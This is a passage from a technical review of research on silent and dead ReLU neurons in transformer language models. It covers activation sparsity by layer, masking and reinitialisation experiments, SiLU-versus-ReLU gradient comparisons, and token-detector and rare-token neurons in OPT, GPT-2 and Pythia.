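The researchers then switched off the top 1% of feed-forward neurons. The share of prompts with the correct answer among the model's ten most likely tokens fell by about 35% in OLMoE and about 96% in OLMo. The mixture-of-experts model thus depended less on its top neurons, even though growth in its scores was more concentrated.

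OLMoE and OLMo differ in more than routing. OLMoE has 16 layers of 65,536 neurons each, while OLMo has 32 layers of 11,008. OLMoE also trained on twice as many tokens, including more code and mathematics. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in data could affect the comparison.

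## A six-layer ReLU transformer whose neurons switch off during training

Every first-layer neuron in the trained T5 model fired at least occasionally, but in a smaller ReLU transformer, most first-layer neurons stopped firing during training. Wild and Anderson (2024) followed this process from the first training step in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*.

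The language model had six layers of 32,768 neurons each, more than ten times as many per layer as T5-Base. It learned to predict the next token in C4, a large collection of web text, over one million training steps with AdamW. The learning rate rose to 0.003 over the first 5,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve.

They counted the neurons that fired on a single token, at least once in a 512-token sequence, and at least once in a batch of 16 sequences (8,192 tokens). The table gives the shares at the end of training. The last column is the share per token divided by the share per batch, which gives the average activation frequency of the neurons in use.

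| Layer | Per token | Per sequence | Per batch | Average frequency of neurons in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 31% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 9% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% | 10% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% | 9% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% | 3% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% | 3% |

The first layer relies on a small set of neurons that fire often, while the last layer uses nearly all its neurons, but each fires on few tokens. Among the last-layer neurons that fire at all in a sequence, the median neuron fires on about three of the 512 tokens. Wild and Anderson suggest that the first layer encodes information in the exact values of a few shared neurons, while the last layer encodes it through which of its many neurons fire. They infer this from firing rates alone and did not examine what the neurons respond to.

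A neuron that is silent on 8,192 tokens may just fire rarely. Rare firing seems to explain little of the silence in the first layer, where going from one sequence to sixteen raised the share of neurons in use by only 1.1 percentage points. The same increase added almost 19 points in the fourth layer, so a larger sample would probably reveal more active neurons there.

### Neurons that switch off and on

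Wild and Anderson also compared the first training batch with the end of training. The last column of this table is calculated from their figures.

| Layer | Active in first batch | Switched off | Switched on | Initially silent neurons that switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 83.8% | 0.05% | 2% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 15.6% | 1.7% | 25% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 22.5% | 2.6% | 29% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 20.2% | 4.3% | 39% |
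| 5 | 88.2% | 10.6% | 8.5% | 72% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 3.8% | 12.2% | 98% |

Most of the neurons in the first layer switched off during training, and only about 16 of those that were silent at the start switched on. The last layer ended with more active neurons than it started with.

Some neurons were silent before any training. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, describes a likely reason. A neuron with random weights fires on some inputs and not others when the inputs are scattered around zero, but tends to fire on all or none of them when they are tightly grouped far from zero. Deeper layers may start with more silent neurons because ReLU activations are never negative, so each layer adds a similar vector to the residual stream for every token.

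The number of neurons firing per token fell early in training, first in the last layer and then in the layers below. The number in use per batch fell later. It fell little in the first 8,000 steps, then dropped sharply in the first layer, and had stabilised in all layers by about step 70,000. While the first layer was losing neurons, the remaining ones fired more often.

### How a silent neuron can fire again

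A silent ReLU neuron gets no gradient, but it can fire again if the layers below change its inputs. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, split the change in a neuron's average pre-activation into three exact terms:

change in average g = (change in w)·(old average input) + (new w)·(change in average input) + change in bias

With the neuron's own weights and bias frozen, only the middle term remains. Suppose the weights are (1, −2) and the average input is (1, 1), so the average g is −1. If training in earlier layers moves the average input to (2, 0.8), the average g rises to 0.4. The gate now opens on some tokens, and even one is enough for the neuron to receive gradient again.

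Changes in earlier layers can also switch neurons off. Nakatsuka and Kubo trained small convolutional networks on a series of image tasks. Just after a new task began, most units in the last hidden layer of one network moved towards negative values, and 97–100% of that movement came from changes in earlier layers. The units recovered later in the same task.

Norton studied game-playing agents that received the screen through a random encoder that was never trained. Because the encoder stayed fixed, changes in its outputs couldn't reactivate a unit that was silent on every screen. In Pong, only 3 to 6 of the 64 units in the next layer were still active after training. Subtracting the average screen from every screen beforehand moved the inputs closer to zero, and 59 to 63 units stayed active.

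This could explain why revival was more common in the deeper layers, because the sixth layer's inputs depend on five trainable layers, while the first layer's depend only on the token embeddings and one attention layer. It doesn't explain why so many first-layer neurons switched off.

### The masking test

To find out whether silent neurons were still useful, Wild and Anderson paused training at step 50,000 and listed every neuron that was silent on the current batch, about 30% of the total. They held those neurons at zero for the remaining 950,000 steps. The model's accuracy did not differ statistically from that of a normally trained model. When they masked the same share of neurons at random instead, performance collapsed.

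So by step 50,000, the model no longer needed any of the silent neurons to revive. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found much the same in image networks, where removing dead units every 1,000 steps made no significant difference to accuracy. With Adam, over 99% of the units that died were still dead at the end of training, compared with about 75% under SGD with momentum.

The active neurons probably kept changing after step 50,000. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Benefit of Activation Sparsity in Pre-training*, trained GPT, BERT and T5 models with about 100 million weights each. The share of zero activations rose from about 50% to 90% within 20,000 steps and then levelled off, but the groups of neurons that fired together continued to change slowly.

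The masking test has three weaknesses as evidence about rarely firing neurons.

- A neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of being silent on 8,192 tokens, so the mask probably removed some working neurons too. Their loss could go unnoticed, because average accuracy depends mostly on common tokens.
- Most randomly chosen neurons are active, so the random mask shows only that the model needs its active neurons. Masking the least active of these would have been a closer comparison.
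- Silent neurons got no gradient in either run. The test shows that they contributed nothing when left alone, but they might have learned something useful if their gradient had been restored, for example by reinitialising their weights.

### Is neuron death an accident?

Wild and Anderson argue that what the model is learning drives neuron death. They disagree with the usual account, in which an unusual batch produces a large update that happens to shut a neuron's gate on every input. They point out that silent neurons can revive, and that few neurons switched off in the first 8,000 steps, which they describe as the period with the highest learning rate. If large updates were killing neurons by accident, Wild and Anderson would expect deaths then too.

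The argument from timing is weak. The learning rate was warming up for 5,000 of those 8,000 steps. If the cosine decay ran over the whole million steps, the rate at step 50,000 was 99.5% of its peak, so the later deaths also happened near the peak learning rate.

Accidental deaths can also start slowly. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues model a unit as a random walk that begins some distance above zero and stops permanently when it reaches zero. With learning rate η and starting distance w₀, the chance that the unit is still active after t steps is

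erf(w₀/√(2ηt))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows from zero. Suppose all units start at the same distance and the learning rate is constant. If 32% have died by step 50,000, only 1.3% had died by step 8,000, because most walks need time to reach zero. An early lull followed by a wave of deaths is therefore what this model of chance predicts.

The levelling-off is harder to explain by chance. The same random walk would kill about three-quarters of the neurons by step one million, even allowing for the falling learning rate, but the share of unused neurons stayed near 30%. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues attribute a similar levelling-off in image networks to the networks fitting their training data perfectly, which leaves no gradient to move the units. A language model trained on a large body of web text is unlikely to fit its data that well. If revivals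 had balanced new deaths, the masked model, which couldn't revive its silent neurons, should have ended up with fewer active ones and probably done worse.

Wild and Anderson also trained models with different peak learning rates. The table gives the share of neurons in use per batch at the end of training.

| Peak learning rate | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37.4% | 55.8% | 77.2% |
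| 0.002 | 24.8% | 63.5% | 72.2% |
| 0.003 | 13.3% | 71.0% | 69.7% |
| 0.005 | 19.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |

Higher learning rates, up to 0.003, left more neurons unused overall, as expected if large updates kill neurons by accident. In the third layer, however, higher learning rates kept more neurons in use. Large updates probably contribute to neuron death, but they can't be the whole cause.

Neurons could also die systematically for reasons that have little to do with what the model learns. Li and colleagues proved that the first gradient steps push activations down, and *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to earlier layers. It also reports that the weights drift towards negative values, which closes more gates. The drift appeared even in a network trained on random inputs and targets, so it doesn't depend on patterns in the data.

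This drift fits the early fall in the number of neurons firing per token. It fits the collapse of the first layer less well, because Shvetsov and colleagues found that the drift was strongest in the first iterations, while most first-layer neurons dropped out after step 8,000. The early drift may have left many gates nearly closed, so that later updates could shut them completely.

The difference between layers is the best evidence that neurons don't switch off purely by accident. All six layers had the same kind of random starting weights and the same learning rate, yet one lost 84% of its neurons and another gained some. Something about a layer's position must matter, but it could be the inputs the layer receives, the size of its gradients, or the features it learns. Wild and Anderson don't separate these possibilities.

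### A second run with narrower layers

If unused neurons were surplus, a model built without them should use nearly all of its neurons and perform about as well. Wild and Anderson tested this by training a model of the usual width, counting the neurons in use in each layer, and then training a new model with that many neurons in each layer.

In every layer, the share of neurons that the new, narrower model used was within five percentage points of the original model's share. In the first layer, the original used 7,455 of 32,768 neurons, or 22.7%, while the new model had 7,455 neurons and used 1,364, or 18.2%. The new model performed substantially worse, so the number of neurons a layer uses doesn't measure how many it needs.

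The masking test removed a similar share of neurons without harm, but it did so partway through training. The masked model began with all its neurons and lost only those that were silent by step 50,000. The narrower model began with a smaller set of random starting weights and then lost some of those as well. Wild and Anderson propose that only a certain fraction of random starting weights suits the features a layer learns. If so, a wide layer benefits from having more candidates at the start, even if many end up silent. Training a narrow model from the original starting weights of the surviving neurons would test this directly.

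Among models with 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 neurons per layer, however, the wider ones used a smaller fraction of their neurons. This fraction also seems to vary between runs, since the first layer ended at 22.7% in this experiment and at 13.3% in the main one.

### Deeper models, larger models and other activation functions

Wild and Anderson compared models with 6, 10 and 14 layers of 16,384 neurons each. The deeper models tended to use more of their neurons per batch. In the 14-layer model, a layer near the middle also used very few of its neurons, so this kind of collapse isn't limited to the first layer.

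These models are all small by current standards. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained gated ReLU models with up to 2 billion weights. They counted a neuron as dead at a training step if it didn't fire on any token in the batch, which held about one million tokens, 128 times as many as in the six-layer study. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, over 30% of neurons were dead, and the number settled after about 1,000 steps. But the training loss included a penalty on activations, and stronger penalties produced more dead neurons, so the result doesn't show how many would die without the penalty.

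With smoother activation functions, gates close about as often as with ReLU, but neurons needn't get stuck. In a GPT model with 124 million weights, Shvetsov and colleagues found that 89.0% of pre-activations were negative with ReLU and 89.3% with GELU, but GELU lets some gradient through closed gates. According to *Sparsing Law* (2024), ReLU models activate a smaller share of their neurons as they train on more data, whereas SiLU models activate a larger share.

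## Two attempts to restore the missing gradient

Wild and Anderson's masking test did not show whether silent neurons would have become useful if they had received gradient. Two groups have tried to restore the missing gradient in larger ReLU language models. Lomeli and colleagues let gradient through closed gates for most of training, and the loss fell. The loss hardly changed when Cetin and colleagues revived neurons that had gone silent.

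### SiLU below zero or above zero

SiLU lets a little output and gradient through below zero, and its output above zero is somewhat smaller than ReLU's. To see which side matters, Lomeli and colleagues trained gated models with each function and with two hybrids. The smaller models had 1.5 billion weights and trained on 47 billion tokens of text and code. The larger ones had 3 billion weights and trained on 80 billion tokens. The training losses are averages over the last 500 steps.

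| Below zero | Above zero | 1.5B, training | 1.5B, held-out | 3B, training | 3B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | SiLU | 2.105 | 2.122 | 1.966 | 1.974 |
| ReLU | ReLU | 2.140 | 2.161 | 2.027 | 2.043 |
| SiLU | ReLU | 2.101 | 2.124 | 1.970 | 1.980 |
| ReLU | SiLU | 2.123 | 2.151 | 2.016 | 2.033 |

In the smaller model, using SiLU only below zero lowered the training loss from 2.140 to 2.101, about as low as using it on both sides. Using it only above zero lowered the loss to 2.123. The difference was clearer on held-out data, where SiLU below zero lowered the loss by 0.029 to 0.037 in the smaller model and by about 0.06 in the larger one, while SiLU above zero never lowered it by more than 0.01. Nearly all of SiLU's advantage therefore comes from closed gates. The results don't include the variation between runs, so differences of a few thousandths may be noise.

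This doesn't show that the gradient is what helps, because using SiLU below zero changes three things at once.

- The closed neuron's own weights receive gradient.
- The closed neuron adds something to the residual stream, which later layers can use even after training has ended.
- Earlier layers receive gradient through the closed neuron.

### Random switching, then ReLU

Lomeli and colleagues also trained models that end up with ReLU but get some of SiLU's gradient during training. Whenever g is negative, the model applies SiLU with probability p and ReLU otherwise. With p = 0.3, a closed gate gets on average 30% of the gradient it would get under SiLU. The model uses only ReLU for the last 5% of training steps and after training. The table gives results, including an average score over 12 benchmarks, for the version that uses SiLU for positive g until the final switch to ReLU.

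| Activation during training | 1.5B, held-out loss | 1.5B, benchmarks | 3B, held-out loss | 3B, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU throughout | 2.161 | 44.1% | 2.043 | 48.6% |
| Random switching, then ReLU | 2.138 | 45.1% | 1.992 | 50.9% |
| SiLU throughout | 2.122 | 45.4% | 1.974 | 51.5% |

Random switching closed about three-fifths of the loss gap between ReLU and SiLU in the smaller model and three-quarters in the larger one. The finished models in the first two rows compute the same function, so the difference between them must come from something that happened during training, not from the outputs of closed gates.

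The restored gradient is the most obvious explanation, but there are others. Random switching adds noise, much as dropout does by switching off random neurons during training. Closed gates also produced outputs for most of training, and the rest of the model adapted to them. In a version that used ReLU above zero throughout, the held-out loss was 2.146 with random switching still on and 2.363 when the researchers silenced every closed gate without further training. The last 5% of training steps then lowered it to 2.141.

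The researchers also counted unused neurons, defined as those whose gate weights had shrunk to less than a thousandth of the average length in their layer. The model trained with ReLU throughout had many, while the model that began training with SiLU had none. But weight decay takes a long time to shrink a silent neuron's weights that far, so the count would miss a neuron that fell silent during the final 5% of training.

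### Switching to ReLU late in training

One result seems to count against the gradient explanation. Lomeli and colleagues trained a model with plain SiLU for 95% of the steps and then switched to ReLU. Its closed gates received SiLU's full gradient until the switch, but the model did no better than one trained with ReLU throughout.

Later work suggests that this model had too little time to adapt. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating*, trained a model with 0.81 billion weights on 80 tokens per weight with SiLU, and then on another 100 tokens per weight with a different activation function. Switching to ReLU gave a loss of 2.159, compared with 2.145 for a model that kept SiLU. Switching only the negative side to ReLU gave 2.153. Without an added penalty on activations, models of various sizes needed up to 25 tokens per weight to regain the loss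 they had before the switch. In the earlier experiment, the final 5% of training covered fewer than two tokens per weight, at a learning rate no more than 1/60 of its peak.

The two studies suggest that closed gates matter more early in training than late. Using ReLU below zero from the start made the held-out loss 1.4% higher than with SiLU at 1.5 billion weights and 3.0% higher at 3 billion. Making the same change late raised the loss by only 0.36% in a model with 0.81 billion weights, and by 0.54% in one with 5.8 billion, even with an added penalty that drove 89% of the larger model's gate activations to zero. If a finished model needed the outputs of its closed gates, removing them late should raise the loss about as much as never having them.

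This comparison is rough because the newer models trained on about six times as many tokens per weight, which may have narrowed the gap. The newer study's main comparison also includes no model that used ReLU from the start.

### ReLU outputs with a borrowed gradient

*The Resurrection of the ReLU* (2025) describes a more direct test in image networks, which changed only the gradient. The forward pass still computed ReLU, but backpropagation used the slope of another function.

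One of these functions was B-SiLU, a shifted version of SiLU. Its slope is 0.40 at g = −1 and stays positive down to about −2.7, so it can open gates that SiLU's own gradient would close further. VGG-16, a convolutional network, reached 64.5% accuracy on a 100-class image task when it used ReLU for the output and B-SiLU for the gradient, and 48.7% when it used B-SiLU for both. Two late layers had many dead neurons under plain ReLU but not with B-SiLU's gradient.

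The benefit didn't carry over to a transformer. In the Swin Transformer, which also classifies images, B-SiLU's gradient lowered accuracy from 61.25% to 57.15%. A substitute gradient can reduce accuracy because it isn't the true gradient of the loss. It changes a closed neuron's weights even though a small change to them leaves the neuron's output at zero. B-SiLU also changes the slope above zero, so the drop in accuracy may not have come from closed neurons.

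Another function, NeLU, keeps ReLU's slope of 1 above zero but has a small negative slope below it. In the Swin Transformer, its accuracy ranged from 61.21% to 61.48%, which differs from plain ReLU's by no more than the variation between runs. This experiment isolates the effect of changing the slope for closed gates. It doesn't test whether reopening them helps, because a negative slope reverses the gradient's effect, as SiLU's slope does far below zero.

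### How an L1 penalty silences neurons

While Lomeli and colleagues let gradient reach all closed gates, Cetin and colleagues acted only on neurons that had stopped firing. Their goal was faster computation, since a program can skip neurons whose activation is exactly zero. They trained gated ReLU models and added an L1 penalty, a term in the loss proportional to the average size of the activations:

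total loss = prediction loss + c × average of |h|, where h = ReLU(g)·u

The penalty affects a neuron only when its gate is open. When g is positive, |h| equals g·|u|, so the penalty's gradient pushes g down by an amount proportional to |u|. When g is negative, neither the penalty nor the prediction loss gives the neuron a gradient, so nothing pushes the neuron's own weights toward reopening the gate.

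The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion weights and 5,632 neurons per layer, trained for 30,000 steps of about a million tokens each. The researchers recommend c = 0.00002. Within about 1,000 steps, that setting left over 30% of neurons silent for whole batches.

The penalty raised the loss from 2.255 to 2.297 and cut the average number of active neurons per token from 911 to 29 in each layer. Mean accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 46.4% to 46.2%. A SiLU model trained without the penalty reached a loss of 2.240 and an accuracy of 47.1%. Its loss was 0.015 lower than that of the ReLU model without the penalty. This is less than half the difference Lomeli and colleagues found at the same model size, though the two studies used different data and amounts of training.

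### Reinitialising dead neurons

To revive dead neurons, Cetin and colleagues partly randomised their gate weights after every training step:

new gate weights = 0.9 × old gate weights + 0.1 × random weights

The random weights come from the same distribution as the model's starting weights, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a neuron stays silent, less than half of its old gate weights remains after seven steps and less than a tenth after 22. The direction of a ReLU gate's weights determines whether it opens, so steadily changing that direction eventually opens the gate on some token. The neuron then receives gradient again and the randomisation stops. The randomisation does not change the up weights or the output vector.

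The formula doesn't fully restore the original state. Repeated averaging shrinks the random part until its standard deviation settles at about 0.0046, less than a quarter of the starting value. A revived neuron may therefore begin with a weak gate.

The method can also damage working neurons that fire very rarely. If tokens were independent, a neuron that fires on one token in a million would be silent in about 35% of batches. Over 100 steps, the method would partially randomise it about 35 times, leaving only 2.5% of its original gate weights. Neurons that fire ten times as often are almost never silent for a whole batch, so the method rarely affects them.

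The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal vectors with many rarely active units. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that the share of units silent in one batch is a noisy measure, because units for rare features often look dead. Its main measure instead uses windows of 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens.

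### Delaying the penalty

Because neurons died so early, Cetin and colleagues also tried delaying the penalty. They trained for 5,000 steps without it, raised it steadily over the next 5,000 and then held it at 0.0003, 15 times the recommended value. The table compares both remedies with the standard recipe.

| Training | c | Dead neurons | Active neurons per token | Loss | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
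| No penalty | 0 | not given | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| Standard penalty | 0.00002 | over 30% | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |
| Penalty with reinitialisation | 0.00002 | almost none | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% |
| Delayed penalty | 0.0003 | almost none | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% |

Reinitialisation raised accuracy by 0.4 points and left the loss at about 2.30. The researchers describe the gain as a small boost, but it could be chance. They treat a 0.3-point difference between two of their larger models as random variation, and adding the standard penalty moved accuracy on single benchmarks by more than a point in both directions.

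The penalty raised the loss by 0.042, and removing nearly all the dead neurons reversed none of that increase. Most of the increase probably comes from the limit on how many neurons can be active at once.

The results with the delayed penalty are weaker evidence about dead neurons, because nearly four times as many neurons were active per token, which alone could explain the 0.004 lower loss. The results do suggest that neurons are most likely to die early in training, since few died under a much stronger penalty once they had trained for 5,000 steps.

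### Why one intervention helped and the other didn't

This table compares each intervention with its own ReLU baseline.

| Intervention | Change in loss |
|---|---|
| SiLU below zero, 1.5B | −0.037 |
| SiLU below zero, 3B | −0.063 |
| Random switching, then ReLU, 1.5B | −0.023 |
| Random switching, then ReLU, 3B | −0.051 |
| Reinitialising dead neurons, 1.5B | +0.001 |
| Delayed and stronger penalty, 1.5B | −0.004 |

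Keeping gradient flowing through closed gates during training helped, and reviving dead neurons made almost no difference to the loss.

The results may differ because the two methods affect different neurons. A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens gets some gradient from SiLU on the other 99%. Reinitialisation never resets it, because it fires thousands of times in every batch. If blocked gradients mainly hold back neurons that still fire, SiLU should help and reinitialisation should not. The results fit this explanation, but neither group measured how the benefit varied with activation frequency.

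Another possibility is that the dead neurons were surplus. Reinitialisation left the number of active neurons per token at 29, so it only spread the same amount of activity over more neurons. If exactly 30% had been dead, the average activation frequency of the others would have been about 0.74%, and reviving all the dead ones would have lowered the average to 0.51%. Some revived neurons may also fire just often enough to avoid being counted as dead, without doing anything useful. Telling these cases apart would require the firing rates of the revived neurons, or a test of what happens when they are removed.

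Reviving units has worked better in some image networks. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) cites evidence that reviving them can affect performance significantly, and gives Neural Rejuvenation as an example. In that method, a unit counts as dead if it has little effect on the output, even if it still fires.

A weaker explanation is that neurons were revived too late, after others had already learned what the revived ones could have contributed. It is weaker because reinitialisation ran after every step and the neurons began dying within the first thirtieth of training.

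Random switching helped models that ended with ReLU, so SiLU's advantage can't come entirely from the outputs of closed gates in the finished model. SiLU below zero also helped without any noise, so the advantage doesn't depend on the noise from random switching. The experiments can't separate the effect of the gradient that reaches a closed neuron's own weights from the effect of the gradient that passes through it to earlier layers. Training a language model with ReLU outputs and SiLU's gradient for only the neurons' own weights would help separate the two effects.

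The different baselines also limit the comparison. Cetin and colleagues tested reinitialisation only with a penalty that reduced activity. In their models without a penalty, replacing ReLU with SiLU lowered the loss by just 0.015, so there may have been little to gain from restoring gradient.

The Muon experiments by Dewulf and colleagues also support intervening throughout training. When they equalised the size of neurons' updates from the start, the neurons' gradients became more equal too, and the correction needed shrank as training went on. This fits the feedback loop they proposed between small updates and small gradients. Most of their models used SwiGLU, which doesn't block a neuron's gradient completely, so neurons can fall behind even without such a block.

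## Neurons for single words and rare words in OPT, GPT-2 and Pythia

The experiments on restoring gradient compared losses and counted active neurons, but didn't examine what individual neurons respond to. Other researchers have looked for neurons that fire on a single word, and for neurons that matter most when the next word is rare. These searches differ because a neuron that fires on "weather" takes the word as input, while a neuron that helps the model predict "weather" has to act one token earlier.

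### Dead neurons in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined Meta's OPT language models, released in 2022, with 125 million to 66 billion weights. The models are old, but they use ReLU, which makes it clear whether a neuron is active. The researchers checked for dead neurons on more than 20 million tokens, including encyclopaedia articles, code, mathematics problems, court opinions and medical abstracts.

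In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often.

The layers with the most dead neurons were also those whose live neurons fired most rarely, so a layer can lose neurons without the remaining ones firing more often. In Wild and Anderson's six-layer model, by contrast, the remaining neurons fired most often in the layer that lost the most neurons.

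Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of the dead neurons may detect patterns too rare to appear in the sample. If tokens were independent, a neuron that fires on average once in 20 million tokens would have a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of that size. It would still fire about 9,000 times over the 180 billion tokens of OPT's training.

The OPT model with 350 million weights had no dead neurons. Unlike the other OPT models, it normalises the residual stream after each attention and feed-forward block instead of before. It has the same activation function and was trained on the same kind of text, so the rarity of patterns in the text can't by itself explain why neurons die in the other models.

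### Neurons that fire on one word

Voita and colleagues then searched more than 5 million tokens for token detectors, neurons that fire if and only if the current token belongs to a small set. A neuron qualified if five or fewer tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time one of those tokens appeared.

The largest model has 5,351 such neurons, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million. Most detect variants of one word, such as "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". Together they cover more than 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary. No single layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, and each layer mostly detects different tokens from the layers below. Similar neurons detect three-token phrases, and the number of phrases they cover jumps in the model with 30 billion weights.

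Token detectors fit the two-pattern model because a ReLU neuron that fires only on "weather" gets no gradient from other words. Neurons that group variants of a word also fit the model, because the variants need similar outputs.

However, a narrow neuron can fire often. One detector in the tenth layer fires on "he", "him" and "himself", which are among the most common words in English. Even a detector for a word that makes up one token in 20,000 would have fired about 9 million times during OPT's training. The existence of detectors is therefore not evidence that they became narrow because they received too little gradient.

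The search also left out the marker that begins each text, because many neurons fire mostly on it. If training texts began with the marker too, some detectors may have received more gradient from it than from their own word. In texts of 2,048 tokens, the marker would be about ten times as common as a word that makes up one token in 20,000.

Rare phrases don't always have their own neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise more than 100 text features from the activations of a few neurons. In early layers, many neurons responded to a large number of unrelated phrases. The model could still recognise "social security" from a combination of such neurons, none of which was specific to the phrase. Neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature,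 such as Python code, were mainly in the middle layers.

These early Pythia neurons don't fit the two-pattern model, in which a shared neuron loses the rarer pattern. The number of patterns may explain the difference. Among thousands of rare phrases, no single one would dominate the gradient as the common pattern does in the two-pattern model.

Recent models with gated neurons also seem to have neurons for single words. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes positive and negative activations separately, and one neuron's negative activations occur on "is" before a definition.

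### How word detectors remove the current word

To see which tokens a detector makes more or less likely, Voita and colleagues multiplied its output vector by the matrix that turns the residual stream into vocabulary scores. When the "weather" detector in the fifth layer fires, it raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow "weather", and lowers the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of token detectors have output vectors that point away from the tokens that trigger them.

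Removing the current token makes sense because the residual stream must eventually encode a prediction of the next one. These neurons subtract the current token directly, whereas earlier work had assumed that other information gradually obscures it.

Lowering the current word's score may also be easy to learn from few examples. The word after "weather" varies, but it is almost never "weather" again. The gradient for lowering the score of "weather" should therefore have the same sign nearly every time, and Adam moves weights furthest when their gradients are consistent.

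Removal is less typical of early layers in gated models. In 12 such models, Gerstner and Schütze compared the direction of each neuron's up weights with that of its output vector. In the early and middle layers, the median neuron added more of what it detected, while in later layers the median neuron tended to remove what it detected. They measured all neurons, though, so word detectors could be an exception.

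### Neurons that fire by position

Some neurons in OPT that at first looked dead fired only on the first few tokens of a text, so Voita and colleagues searched for neurons whose firing depends on position. They ran 2,048-token texts through the models and calculated the mutual information between a token's position and whether a neuron fired, which measures how well position predicts firing.

In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons each fired on a repeating series of position ranges. Their ranges were shifted copies of one another and together covered every position. Models with 6.7 billion weights or more had no neurons with this repeating pattern, though they had other neurons whose firing depended on position.

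Neurons that form late in training aren't always learning rare patterns. When the researchers retrained the smallest model on a different dataset, the repeating neurons were present after 300,000 batches but not after 150,000. Rarity can't explain this delay, because every full-length text contains every position. The pattern may instead be hard to learn.

### Measuring influence on rare words

In two 2025 papers, Liu, Wang and Li searched for neurons by their effect on predictions, looking only at the last feed-forward layer. *Emergent Specialization* covers Pythia models with 70 and 410 million weights and GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. The follow-up, *Distributed Specialization*, adds Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

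They used mean ablation, which Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, had applied to the same layer. It replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a sample of text:

new stream = old stream + (average activation − actual activation) × output vector

If a neuron's average activation is 0.2 and its activation on some token is 1.5, the ablation subtracts 1.3 times its output vector. The neuron's score is the average absolute change in loss over the tested tokens, which Liu, Wang and Li drew from a sample of 25,088 tokens of web text.

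The definition of a rare word differs between the two papers, and again in a companion paper, Liu (2025), *No Clustering, No Routing*.

| Paper | Rare words | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Specialization* | below the 50th percentile of frequency, correctly spelled English words only | none |
| *Distributed Specialization* | below the 15th percentile, after removing the very rarest tokens | above the 15th percentile |
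| *No Clustering, No Routing* | below the 50th percentile | above the 50th percentile |

The follow-up left out the rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently. Its results therefore don't cover the words that should have the most severe shortage of training examples.

The score also tends to be higher for rare words even if no neuron specialises in them. Models usually give rare words lower probabilities, so the same change in a neuron's output has a larger effect on their loss. For example, suppose an ablation lowers the correct word's logit by 0.1. The loss rises by about 0.01 if the model gave that word a probability of 90%, but by about 0.1 if the model gave it 0.1%.

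### A few neurons with most of the influence

When Liu and colleagues ranked the neurons of Pythia-410M by their influence on rare words, they found three groups. The top 1.7%, about 70 of the layer's 4,096 neurons, formed what they call a plateau. The next 11% or so followed a power law:

log(change in loss) ≈ −κ·log(rank) + β

The influence of the remaining 87.4% fell off faster than the power law. Despite its name, the plateau has roughly the same slope as the power law, but its neurons have more influence than the formula predicts. Liu, Wang and Li call these rare-token neurons. Some raise the probability of rare words and others lower it.

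*Distributed Specialization* reports a plateau of about 1% of neurons for rare words and no plateau for common words. This comparison is the best evidence that the plateau is related to rarity. The higher sensitivity of rare words would raise all neurons' scores, but it wouldn't obviously raise a few neurons' scores more than the rest.

But common words also depend on very few neurons. Liu measured κ = 1.84 for them, so doubling a neuron's rank cuts its influence by 72%. If the formula held for the whole layer, the top neuron would have more than half of the total influence. Rare words differ in that their top 15 to 20 neurons had at least 1.6 times the influence that the formula predicted.

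The plateau's edge isn't sharp either. The companion paper reports 15 to 20 neurons, far fewer than the 70 in the first paper, though both papers studied Pythia-410M.

Pythia has public checkpoints from throughout training, so Liu and colleagues could follow the plateau as it formed. Early in training, the top neurons' influence matched the power law. Later, the influence of about the top four exceeded it, and towards the end that of about the top 20 did. The plateau's late appearance is compatible with the two-pattern prediction that neurons for rare patterns form later. But the paper doesn't show when neurons for common words became influential, so whether they did so before the plateau neurons remains unknown.

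Losses on individual tokens support the predicted order more directly. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on each token of a fixed test set. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped quickly and then levelled off, much like the S-shaped curve of the two-pattern model. The model learned rare tokens later, and it learned each token at a similar time in separate training runs. Losses don't show which neurons changed, because they don't measure activations.

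### Do rare-token neurons fire together?

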